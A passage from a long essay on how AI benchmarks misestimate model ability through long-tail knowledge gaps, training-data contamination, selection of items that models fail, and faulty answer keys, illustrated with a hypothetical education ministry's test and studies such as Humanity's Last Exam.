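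The largest models have usually stored rare facts but can't always retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether a model could complete a fact within its original Wikipedia passage, a sign that the model had stored it. It then asked about the fact without the passage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting it reason before answering added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones, which reduced the gap to 12.5 points. All of these facts appear in Wikipedia, so the gap may well be wider for more obscure ones, such as a small country's rules on special-needs support.

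Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Sixteen of the models fit this formula reasonably well, with about 60% of the variation explained:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, P is the number of parameters (apparently in billions), and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for the amount of training data about it. By this formula, a model that scores 0.50 on a topic with 32 works would score 0.89 on a topic with 1.2 million. Making a model ten times larger raises its score about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

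DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas and 0.90 on climate change. The comparison is slightly misleading, because across all 24 topics the model's scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of works on each topic. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model getting nearly everything right. The task also exaggerates the effect of rarity, since a model can pick ten famous works on climate change from more than a million but has only 32 to choose from on rural dropout.

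*Beyond Questions* (2026) gives a less extreme result for another strong model. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the expected facts that it produced, was 24.2% for the least popular of 600 people, places and other entities, and 38.7% for the most popular. Its statements were correct about as often for both groups, at 76% and 79%. For the less popular entities, GPT-5.4 mostly produced fewer facts, rather than the fluent falsehoods that the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns models often give on rare topics.

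Search can supply facts that a model doesn't remember. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia paragraphs from a simple search engine helped most on rare questions, and *Look It Up* (2025) reports substantial gains from the web search built into recent models. But search also works less well for rare subjects. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system that looked up facts to answer questions about pictures got 74.3% right for the most-viewed subjects and 41.2% for the least-viewed. In 26% of the failures examined, the subject was missing from the collection it searched. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that retrieval programs also tend to miss rare subjects that are in the collection. Search also can't supply what the ministry's teachers learned from colleagues and never wrote down.

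These gaps can replace the invented one in the ministry's example. The share of widely documented content is 45 percentage points higher in the contractor's test than in the blueprint, so the test overstates a model's score by 0.45 times the gap between its scores on widely documented and rare content.

| Gap measured by | Model | Common | Rare | Gap | Overstatement on the contractor's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
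| Ye and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 | 15 points |
| Ye and colleagues | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 | 11 points |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini-3-Pro, answering directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 | 10 points |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning first | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 | 6 points |
| *Beyond Questions* | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 24.2% | 14.5 | 7 points |
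| *Salient Knowledge Pathways* | A system with retrieval | 74.3% | 41.2% | 33.1 | 15 points |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to form a ranking. Most rows also compare extremes of popularity, while much of a real job lies in between. The overstatement has become smaller for the strongest models and is probably below the 20 points in the example, but it is still large enough to reverse the decision of a buyer who has set a pass mark.

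All of the evidence above is about facts. Ye and colleagues found that in mathematics, a problem's difficulty mattered more than whether the model had seen it in training. Adapting a worksheet for a weaker reader takes skill as well as knowledge, and none of these studies measured how much performance on such tasks depends on what the training data covers.

### How it happens without anyone intending it

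Benchmark makers need many items with reliable answers, so they look where such items are easy to get. Few of them intend to make a model look better than it is.

Existing tests are one source of benchmark content. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed in November 2025, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources, with many doing both. (The review later gives 38.2% as the figure for earlier benchmarks and exams combined, which can't be right if earlier benchmarks alone account for 42.6%.) Convenience sampling, which means using whatever datasets are readily available, supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%.

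Reusing exam questions can skew what a benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles less convenient ones. Kardanova and colleagues object that MMLU takes questions from freely accessible websites, including practice material for graduate admission and for a licensing exam in psychology. Such material is plentiful online because candidates study from it. A benchmark that borrows it may therefore be contaminated, and may also overrepresent what people study for exams.

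Item writers can also ask a language model for questions, as the makers of 31.2% of the reviewed benchmarks did. Li tried this with GPT-5, asking for questions at specified levels of obscurity. About 82% of the questions fell into the two least obscure of the seven levels, whichever level he asked for. A model can't write a question and its answer about facts it hasn't learned. For the harder levels, he had to start from databases instead, which is roughly what item writers have to do when they follow a blueprint.

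The need for a certain answer key pushes in the same direction. The makers of *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles and then checked 1,000 of them. Only 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Using the wider web, the checkers could neither confirm nor refute about 43% of the claims. Less than 1% were clearly false, so the difficulty was mostly a lack of documents to check against. Someone writing test items would drop the subjects behind those claims and keep the ones with a good Wikipedia page. (Benchmarks for AI agents lean towards programming for a similar reason, since running the code shows whether it works.)

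Bean and colleagues counted where items came from, but did not measure how uneven the content was. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) examined the content in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of labeled concepts, and measured how strongly each concept appeared in ten common benchmarks. A few concepts dominated. English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, was among the best covered, while the 314 missing concepts included legal ones. None of the ten benchmarks was built for a particular profession, so these results only suggest what happens when nobody plans the mix of content.

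Sometimes it is right to choose benchmark questions based on the training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) limits the questions in its FACTS Parametric benchmark to those whose answers are in Wikipedia, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model recalls facts it has had a chance to learn. A question about something absent from the training data would not measure that. The restriction is a flaw only if someone reads the score as a measure of how much a model knows about a job.

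### Professional knowledge is published too

A test that follows a professional standard can still overlap with the model's training data. Curricula, statutes and licensing outlines are public, and textbooks explain them at length. Developers train on as much of the web as they can get, so a benchmark built from the standard seems to overlap with the training data as much as one built from that data.

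A benchmark of published professional knowledge may overlap with a model's training data, but most of that overlap is harmless. An education ministry wants its teachers to have read the assessment rules, and it should want the same of a model. The overlap becomes a problem when the model has read the test items themselves. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) extends the concern to any "semantically neighboring information sufficient to point toward the correct answer". That broader standard makes sense for a puzzle meant to test whether a model can work something out, but for professional knowledge it would count every textbook as a leak.

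Reworded copies of benchmark items are hard to remove from training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy* points out that deleting exact copies leaves paraphrases, worked solutions and discussions behind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that reworded duplicates were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, although its developers had tried hard to filter them out.

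Leaked items raise scores by widely varying amounts. Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on GSM8K problems that were in its training data and on others from the same collection that were not. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 6 points higher on the problems it had trained on, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a larger effect from deliberate contamination. A small model was trained on six complete benchmarks, three times over, and its average score rose from 42.5% to 53.3%. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised scores on public benchmarks by up to 4%.

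Kardanova and colleagues write that their approach will resolve the problem of leaked data. New items do resolve it, but only until they leak too. A blueprint lasts longer because it can stay the same while the items change, and it can even be public. Knowing that the test has 250 items on assessment rules doesn't give away any answers. If a developer responds by adding those rules to the training data, the ministry's teachers benefit.

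The ministry could replace a quarter of its items every year. The 34 experts in Moscow wrote about 116 items each, so 250 new items would be about as many as two of them wrote, though the new items would also need review. Keeping scores comparable is harder. If this year's new items are more difficult, a model will seem to have got worse. Exam boards repeat some old items in each new edition and use them to adjust the scale, but this gives those items more time to leak.

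Keeping items private avoids much of the rewriting but has other drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the answer keys or repeat the evaluation. Wang and colleagues recommend controlled access but acknowledge that public benchmarks make evaluation fair and reproducible. Testing a commercial model also normally means sending the items to its developer's servers, so the ministry would need a contract that forbids the developer to keep them.

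FACTS Parametric compromises by making 1,052 items public and keeping 1,052 private. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained on it. This comparison only catches large leaks. If the ministry split its 1,000 items in half, chance alone could separate the two scores by up to about 6 points for a model scoring around 63%. The comparison also can't detect content that follows the training data, because both halves share it. Both halves of FACTS Parametric keep to what is in Wikipedia, and both halves of the contractor's test would give 83%.

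### Avoiding everything the model has read

A test maker may overcorrect and avoid content that the training data covers well. Kardanova and colleagues did this to some extent when they steered writers away from popular sources. If the contractor's proportions are reversed, with 150 items on widely documented content and 850 on the rest, the same model scores 52%, which is 11 points too low.

A subject is often widely documented because many people need it. Every primary teacher explains fractions, and a test that left out fractions because the web is full of worksheets on them would miss a model that explains them badly.

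The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes LPFQA, a recent benchmark that deliberately focuses on rare knowledge, as a set of uncommon questions from professional forums in fields such as finance, engineering and medicine. These are real questions from people at work, which makes them considerably better than trivia. But people tend to post on a forum when they can't get an answer from a handbook or a colleague, so the questions overrepresent unusual problems. LPFQA would therefore be useful alongside a test based on a blueprint, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

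Ye and colleagues wanted questions whose answers could not have been in OLMo 2's training data, so they chose events from after its release. As a further precaution, they put each question to three versions of the model, 11 times each, and discarded any question that was answered correctly even once. This also selected for questions that the models fail, and they acknowledge that the remaining questions may not represent recent events in general.

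## Content chosen because current models fail it

Content is failure-selected when benchmark makers keep an item because one or more current models got it wrong. They can run models on an existing set of questions and delete the ones the models get right, or ask people to write questions until a model fails one. Ye and colleagues threw out every question their models could answer because they wanted facts the models had never read, but benchmark makers more often do this to make a test harder.

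Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) sought harder questions for *MedXpertQA* because OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored 96% on an older benchmark of medical licensing questions. They collected 37,543 existing questions, mostly from American licensing and specialty board exams. They dropped questions that people had found easy, then those that any of the weaker models on an eight-model panel answered correctly in all four attempts. That left 4,737 questions, and checks for duplicates and errors removed only another 277.

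None of these steps restores the share that each subject had in the original exams. Questions with images made up 29% of the collection, 51% after the human step and 45% after the model step. Nobody had decided that images deserve 45% of a medical test. (About a sixth of the questions had no data on human answers and skipped the human step, which may explain part of the jump.)

### Humanity's Last Exam

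Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark that people wrote for models to fail. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026). The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics, contributed.

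Each contributor submitted a question with its answer and a full solution. The organizers' software first tested the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if at most one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to 6,000 candidates. After a final round of approval, the organizers published 2,500 questions and kept others private.

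On the finished exam, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. The makers write that such low scores are "partially by design". The scores are above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. DeepSeek R1, which was not a filter model, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, so the questions are hard for other models too.

The exam can't measure how models do on the other 57,000 or so attempts, which were excluded because models handled them too well. The makers also used models with web search to find and remove questions whose answers were easy to look up. This is reasonable for an exam at the edge of academic knowledge, which is all its makers claim it to be. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and neither law nor teaching has its own category. A test for a legal assistant made the same way would leave out much of what a new lawyer does every week.

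### What the filter leaves of the ministry's test

Model A scores 63% on the education ministry's test. Suppose the ministry wants a harder test and keeps only the items that model A fails. It keeps 40 of the 400 widely documented items and 330 of the 600 rarely documented ones. Rarely documented content grows from 60% of the test to 89%, and the number of items on general teaching methods and child development falls from 150 to about 15.

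Model A now scores zero, whatever its ability. To see the effect on other models, consider two more invented ones. Model B is exactly as good as A on both kinds of content, and model C is worse on both. Assume that within each kind of content, their mistakes are independent of A's.

| Model | Widely documented | Rarely documented | Score on all 1,000 items | Score on the 370 items that A failed |
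|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 63% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 45% | 63% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 56% | 44% |

If the ministry had filtered with B instead, A would score 50% and B would score zero. If B made exactly the same mistakes as A, it would also score zero on the items A failed. Real models fall between these two cases, so a score on these 370 items depends both on how good a model is and on how closely its mistakes match A's.

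Requiring several filter models to all fail an item, as Humanity's Last Exam does for exact-answer questions, skews the surviving items further toward rarely documented material. If both A and B must fail an item, only about 4 widely documented items survive, against 182 rarely documented ones. A looser rule keeps far more items. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, tested 2,200 candidate questions on four models. All four failed only 147 of the questions, but at least two failed 1,013, and *ARCH-B* sent all 1,013 to human review.

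The ministry could restore the blueprint's proportions of 40 to 60 by filtering within each kind of content, for example by keeping all 40 failed items on widely documented content and 60 of the 330 other failed items. But A would still score zero, and the test would still contain only the part of each subject that A gets wrong.

### What happens to rankings

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which describes an early benchmark of the same name, reports enough results to show the same effect in real models. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or impossible to determine. Paid workers wrote statements and saw at once how a model classified them. They kept trying until the model was wrong or they ran out of attempts, with a limit of five in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers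 then checked that the model really was wrong. The researchers trained a stronger model partly on the resulting examples and started a new round against it.

In the first round, the workers wrote examples meant to fool BERT. In the second, they wrote examples meant to fool several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model. SNLI is an older, unfiltered benchmark of the same kind. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

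| Model | Training data | SNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% |
| BERT | Standard and round 1 | 91.3% | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| RoBERTa | Standard, round 1 and a fact-checking set | 92.8% | 68.7% | 19.3% |

With standard training, the two models score about one point apart on SNLI but 48 points apart on the questions written against BERT. The order reverses in round 2, where workers wrote questions against the kind of RoBERTa in the last row. That RoBERTa scores 13 points below a BERT that does worse on everything else in the table.

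Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this more systematically. They filtered four datasets with 18 models, all tiny by present standards. Their method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items, removes those that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few items are left to remove. On MNLI, another inference dataset, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

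The models' ranking changed with the filter, especially when the filter was strong. A model almost always fell several places when the filter was built on that model, and it never rose. The filters also tended to select items on which the five human annotators disagreed. Some of these items may be difficult and others mislabeled, but the researchers could not tell which.

Phang and colleagues suggest that part of the reshuffling is chance, because models that score close to guessing differ mostly by luck. Newer evidence supports them. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Justin Li (2026) studied benchmarks whose makers let a panel of models vote on which items to keep. He first proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a panel of four models keeps an item if fewer than two of them solve it. Model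 A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the item. If A also solves it, the item is removed and A loses a point it would have had. If A fails, the item stays and counts against A.

The penalty is smaller when the panel is larger. Li drew random panels from archived results for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. A model lost 4.1 points by belonging to a panel of 8 and 0.4 points by belonging to a panel of 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.5 points on a panel of 8 and 1.0 on a panel of 64. When half of a panel of 8 came from one model family, models from that family outside the panel also scored about 0.7 points lower than under a more varied panel.

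Li then looked at MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its makers had removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of the eight came from the Llama 2 family. Among the 35 systems that did clearly better than guessing on the remaining MMLU questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed places, which is what a random selection of questions would produce. When Li included descendants of the eight models, 36 pairs clearly reversed, and in each the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. MMLU-Pro's makers also removed questions after a later review, and Li can't separate the effects of that review from those of filtering with the eight models.

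When the models are strong and the filter is mild, a buyer who only wants to know which model is better therefore runs little risk of being misled. But the ministry also wants to know whether any of the models is good enough, and for that it needs the level of the score. Even a mild filter lowers that level by an amount that depends on which models were on the panel.

### Bowman and Dahl's argument

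The fullest argument against failure selection is from Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*. (Bowman also worked on the study with 18 filters, so the argument and some of the evidence come from the same person.)

Like Messick, they want a benchmark to cover all the skills the task requires, because only then is a higher score strong evidence of a better system. Filtering removes items on skills that the filter model already has, even when the task requires them. For example, only 15 of the ministry's items on general teaching methods remained after filtering.

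Bowman and Dahl argue that if a new model makes mistakes the filter model did not make, the filter has removed the items that would reveal them. A developer can therefore top the leaderboard with a model that makes fewer errors or with one that merely makes different errors. They suggest one way to cheat, which is to avoid all the data the filter model was trained on, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. Model C in the ministry's example gets its 44% by making different errors, although no one cheated.

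They conclude that collecting items which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such a collection can leave out skills the benchmark should test, and makers can deal with the real defects of older benchmarks directly, by writing better items, checking the answer keys and making the tests larger.

The step about incentives is the weakest. It matters most if new models are bad at things older models could do. The pairs Li examined suggest this seldom changes the ranking of strong models. The step may also have mattered more in 2021, when a benchmark usually had one filter model and researchers could train a rival to it in a week. The step about coverage doesn't depend on any of this.

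The remedy of larger tests requires far more questions as models improve, by Bowman and Dahl's own calculation. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as many questions. They think a few thousand questions are enough for the first, so the second would take a few hundred thousand, which is more than any ministry will write about its own assessment rules.

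### What failed items are good for

The best reason to look for items that models fail is that an item every model passes can't help to rank them. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that in a collection of medical exam questions, almost half of the items were answered correctly by all twelve models tested, and fewer than 4% by none. In *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how makers of tests for people deal with this problem. They try out items on a sample of people first, and check that the items cover a range of difficulty and that people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get each one right.

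Removing the items that every model passes is different from keeping only the items that one model fails. Suppose two models get 800 and 760 of 1,000 items right, including 500 that every model passes. Without those 500, the scores are 60% and 52% instead of 80% and 76%. The order is the same, and running the test costs half as much. The ministry can add the 500 back when it reports the level, as long as it occasionally checks that new models still pass them. If it keeps only the items that the first model fails, it can't recover the order or the level.

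Nie and colleagues argued in 2019 that fixed benchmarks were becoming obsolete too fast and that models were scoring well by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. People who can see a model's answers are good at finding where it relies on such patterns, and if they keep writing questions against each new model, the benchmark changes as models improve. In the study, workers got a confirmed mistake from BERT in 18% of first-round attempts, and from the models used in the second and third rounds in 8% and 9%. Training BERT on the other first-round questions raised its score on that round's test from 0% to 44% and barely changed its scores on the standard tests. Data of this kind is well suited to a developer who wants to improve a model.

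Defenders of professional standards should worry most about the last argument. Standards, like the exams Fauss discusses, leave out abilities that everyone in the job has. No list of a teacher's duties, for example, includes being able to count the pupils in a photograph. If a model can't do this, somebody has to notice the failure before anyone can add the task to a test.

### Humanity's First Exam

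Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* from elementary mistakes made by leading models. They started with social media posts mocking such mistakes, then wrote similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. For each question they kept, they wrote variants with small changes, which had to cause at least one failure on a panel of seven models.

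Four people also answered each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept the question only if at least three got it right. After further checks they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. People got 91% of the original questions in these families right, usually in about a minute.

The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. A large drop is expected because small error rates add up. A model with a 1% chance of error on each answer, independently of the others, would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. But chance doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because across the models about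 half of it came from questions that a model failed on every try.

These items are hard to dismiss as irrelevant just because models fail them. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, and a school assistant that reads photographed homework needs to perceive things correctly. How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the tasks people did best and the models did worst.

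Exams written for people will miss such failures, but this is a stronger argument against copying exams than against following a professional standard. A professional standard for teachers includes grading homework. If item writers supply a photograph of a pupil's actual page, the model has to read the handwriting, even if nobody listed that as a skill. Item writers usually type out the page first, which removes the part that the model may fail. Hong and colleagues left some questions with images out of their Korean benchmark, which probably made it easier for the models than the real exams are.

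The high scores also show how much the strictness of a filter matters. A question needed only one failure in 20 tries to be included, and 16 of the 18 models were released after the questions were finished. Even so, Kelly and colleagues warn that their questions are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries". GPT-6.2 Astra answered 2.2% of the questions wrong, but they were picked to expose blind spots in slightly older models. Its error rate in a school could be lower, because most requests are nothing like these questions, or higher, because many requests are longer and leave more room for error.

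### Finding a weakness and measuring how often it matters

A weakness test shows that a model can fail in a certain way. One confirmed failure is enough, however hard the testers had to look. A representative test estimates how often a model fails at work, so the accuracy of that estimate depends on how the test's makers chose the items. Both exams named after humanity are weakness tests.

Representative tests are poor at finding rare but serious failures. Suppose a model puts one pupil's medical details into another pupil's report once in every 2,000 requests. The ministry's 1,000-item test has a 61% chance of containing no such case. If 10,000 teachers each make 20 requests a day, the error will happen about 100 times a day. A few people who spend a week trying to make the model leak records are much more likely to find the problem than any test built from a blueprint.

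To estimate how often a weakness will cause mistakes in use, the ministry needs to know how often the relevant situation comes up. Suppose testers find that the model misreads crossed-out answers in 30% of photographed worksheets that contain them. If 2% of a random sample of teachers' actual requests include such a worksheet, the model will make this mistake in about 0.6% of requests. Without the sample, the ministry can't tell whether the 30% means a daily nuisance or a problem that most teachers will never see.

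The ministry can publish both kinds of result for the same model if it doesn't average them. It would report the 63% as the representative result, with a separate score for each row of the blueprint. Alongside that, it would list known weaknesses, with how often each situation arises, how many attempts the testers needed, and which models they were trying to make fail. Li recommends naming the filter models and their families, stating the exact rule for keeping an item, and reporting the filter models' scores separately from other models' scores.

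Recording the number of attempts allows a fair comparison between systems. Bowman and Dahl propose competitions in which people try to find valid failures in several systems, and the system whose failures are hardest to find wins. They would hold these occasionally and use an ordinary benchmark for frequent evaluations. The same people would have to spend the same effort on each system. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam, 13,000 successes in 70,000 attempts, can't be used to compare systems because contributors wrote against all the filter models at once and could keep revising a question until it worked.

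Some weaknesses on the list will involve material common enough to belong in the blueprint. If teachers send in photographed worksheets every day, the ministry should replace some of its typed exercises with photographs, in about the proportion teachers use them. It should include worksheets the model reads correctly as well as ones it misreads.

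## Why questions that every model fails are often faulty

The calculations for the ministry's test have so far assumed that every answer key is right. In a set of 1,000 items, some keys will be wrong, and bad wording will leave a few questions without a single correct answer. A model loses the mark on these faulty items however much it knows, so a benchmark maker who keeps every item a model gets wrong will keep faulty items along with those the model failed through its own mistakes.

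*SABRE* (2026) describes a procedure for generating hard questions about pictures, and people check every question that the filter model fails. A failure may reveal a real weakness in the model, but it may also come from a flawed image, an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

### How filtering concentrates the faults

Suppose that a share p of N items is faulty, and that a fraction s of the faulty items and a fraction f of all items survive the filter. Then spN faulty items survive, out of fN survivors in total. Dividing one by the other gives

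share of faulty items after filtering = (p × s) ÷ f

If 50 of the ministry's 1,000 items are faulty, p is 5%. A strict panel of models fails 10% of the 950 sound items and 95% of the faulty ones, because models seldom match a wrong answer key by chance. The panel therefore fails about 48 faulty items and 95 sound ones, so f is 14.25%. The share of these failed items that are faulty is 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.1425, or one in three.

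As models improve, they answer more of the sound items, but the wrong keys stay wrong.

| Sound items that the models fail | Sound survivors | Faulty survivors | Faulty share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 48 | 33% |
| 2% | 19 | 48 | 71% |

The share of items that were faulty before filtering matters as much as the filter. If 15% were faulty, and the models failed 10% of the sound ones, 63% of the items the filter kept would be faulty. This is a concern for a field like teaching, where good practitioners often disagree about the right answer and some answer keys are bound to be doubtful.

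Because a third of the remaining questions are faulty, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score only about 67%. The ministry might then conclude that the model didn't know a third of the job.

### Fifty thousand relabeled photographs

Measuring this effect requires a large set of items whose faults are already known. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one official label from a list of 1,000 classes. Two teams have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images. In the more recent relabeling, which Guo treats as correct, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. An official label counts as wrong if it matches none of those objects. This is true of 11.1% of the images.

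Guo ran 103 public image classifiers on the photographs and counted how many of the images they failed had wrong labels. A single ResNet-50, an older classifier, fails about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group fail the same 1,892 images. Annotators reached a clear verdict on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Under the other team's relabeling, the figure is 69%.

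Running the formula backward on these numbers shows that only about a fifth of the wrongly labeled images survive all 66 classifiers, far fewer than the 95% in the ministry's example. Wrongly labeled images still make up a larger share of the surviving set than of the original one, because fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled images survive.

Another 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labeled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% are correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognized, the kind of image that filtering for difficulty is meant to find.

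To find errors, people who clean up datasets rank images by how confident classifiers are in the official label. Guo also tried this, taking as many of the lowest-confidence images as there were images that all 66 classifiers had failed. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and most were images that all 66 had failed. A filter that selects only questions every model fails therefore works much like an error detector, but the benchmark maker keeps those questions instead of correcting or removing them.

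The effect was even stronger on two other image sets. In a replication of ImageNet, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled. In CIFAR-10, a set of simple pictures, fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, but 7 of the 13 images left by one of the strictest filters were mislabeled. Classifiers rarely fail correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, so few of those passed the filter.

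There are exceptions. ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, has no measurable excess of wrong labels. One annotator checked the labels of 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers and found 10% of the 140 clear cases wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. The annotator marked the other 60 as unclear, so the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. In AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that people wrote to fool models, the official answer lacked majority support for 10.5% of the questions, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set. Guo had expected annotators to disagree more often about AdVQA.

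Both exceptions may be due to human checks after the filtering. Annotators picked out clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A, and AdVQA excludes questions that annotators judged invalid. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet images without such a check, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%.

All of these figures are for images, and Guo's companion study of text benchmarks is still in preparation. The formula applies to any item, but the survival rates may differ for text. An image classifier can match a wrong label by confusing two similar dog breeds, but a language model that has to give an exact number is less likely to repeat the item writer's mistake, which would make the problem worse for text.

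### Humanity's Last Exam under audit

The most thoroughly checked text benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, whose contributors had to write questions that several models failed. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the exam's biology and chemistry questions. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when compared with the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

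*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the response from the exam's makers, confirms that they had not expected reviewers to verify each solution in full. But it reports that experts disagreed with the key on only about 18% of biology, chemistry and health questions, after several experts had looked at each question and its author had replied. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as bad. Much of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from how each side counted objections.

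The makers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are not in the literature, and that in several cases one reviewer knew of something important, such as a decades-old paper, that others had missed. These are fair points about whether an answer is true, but they do less to defend the question, because nobody else can check an answer key that rests on one person's unpublished results.

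The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, based on two samples of 200 questions that students at leading American universities worked through. After the first sample, they removed or revised other questions with similar problems.

Even careful contributors can produce a rate like that. About 13,000 of 70,000 logged attempts got past the models, so f was about 19%. If 3% of the attempts had been faulty and 95% of those had survived, about 15% of the survivors would have been faulty before review. Academics writing questions at the edge of their own field probably make mistakes more than 3% of the time, so the reviewers presumably caught some of the faulty questions.

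In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up 73% of the exam, but not all of those questions are faulty. The revised group includes some questions whose only defect was in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and others with garbled notation. The uncertain questions are those the experts could not settle, including most of the engineering and humanities questions that they had not initially passed.

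After Zhai and colleagues' revisions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the text-only questions rose from 33% to 43%. On the items where they had changed the question or the answer key, it rose from 14% to 52%. If the whole ten-point gain came from these items, they make up about 26% of the text-only set, and most other models' results imply nearly the same share.

Some corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how much of the draft a model accepts when it does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all, because the two jobs run differently on the hardware and produce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly all, which is correct in theory, but an engineer might defend the original. The team also used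 models to propose repairs and flag questions for further review. Experts made the final decisions, but the process may still have favored answers that models tend to give.

### Faulty questions, wrong keys and bad grading

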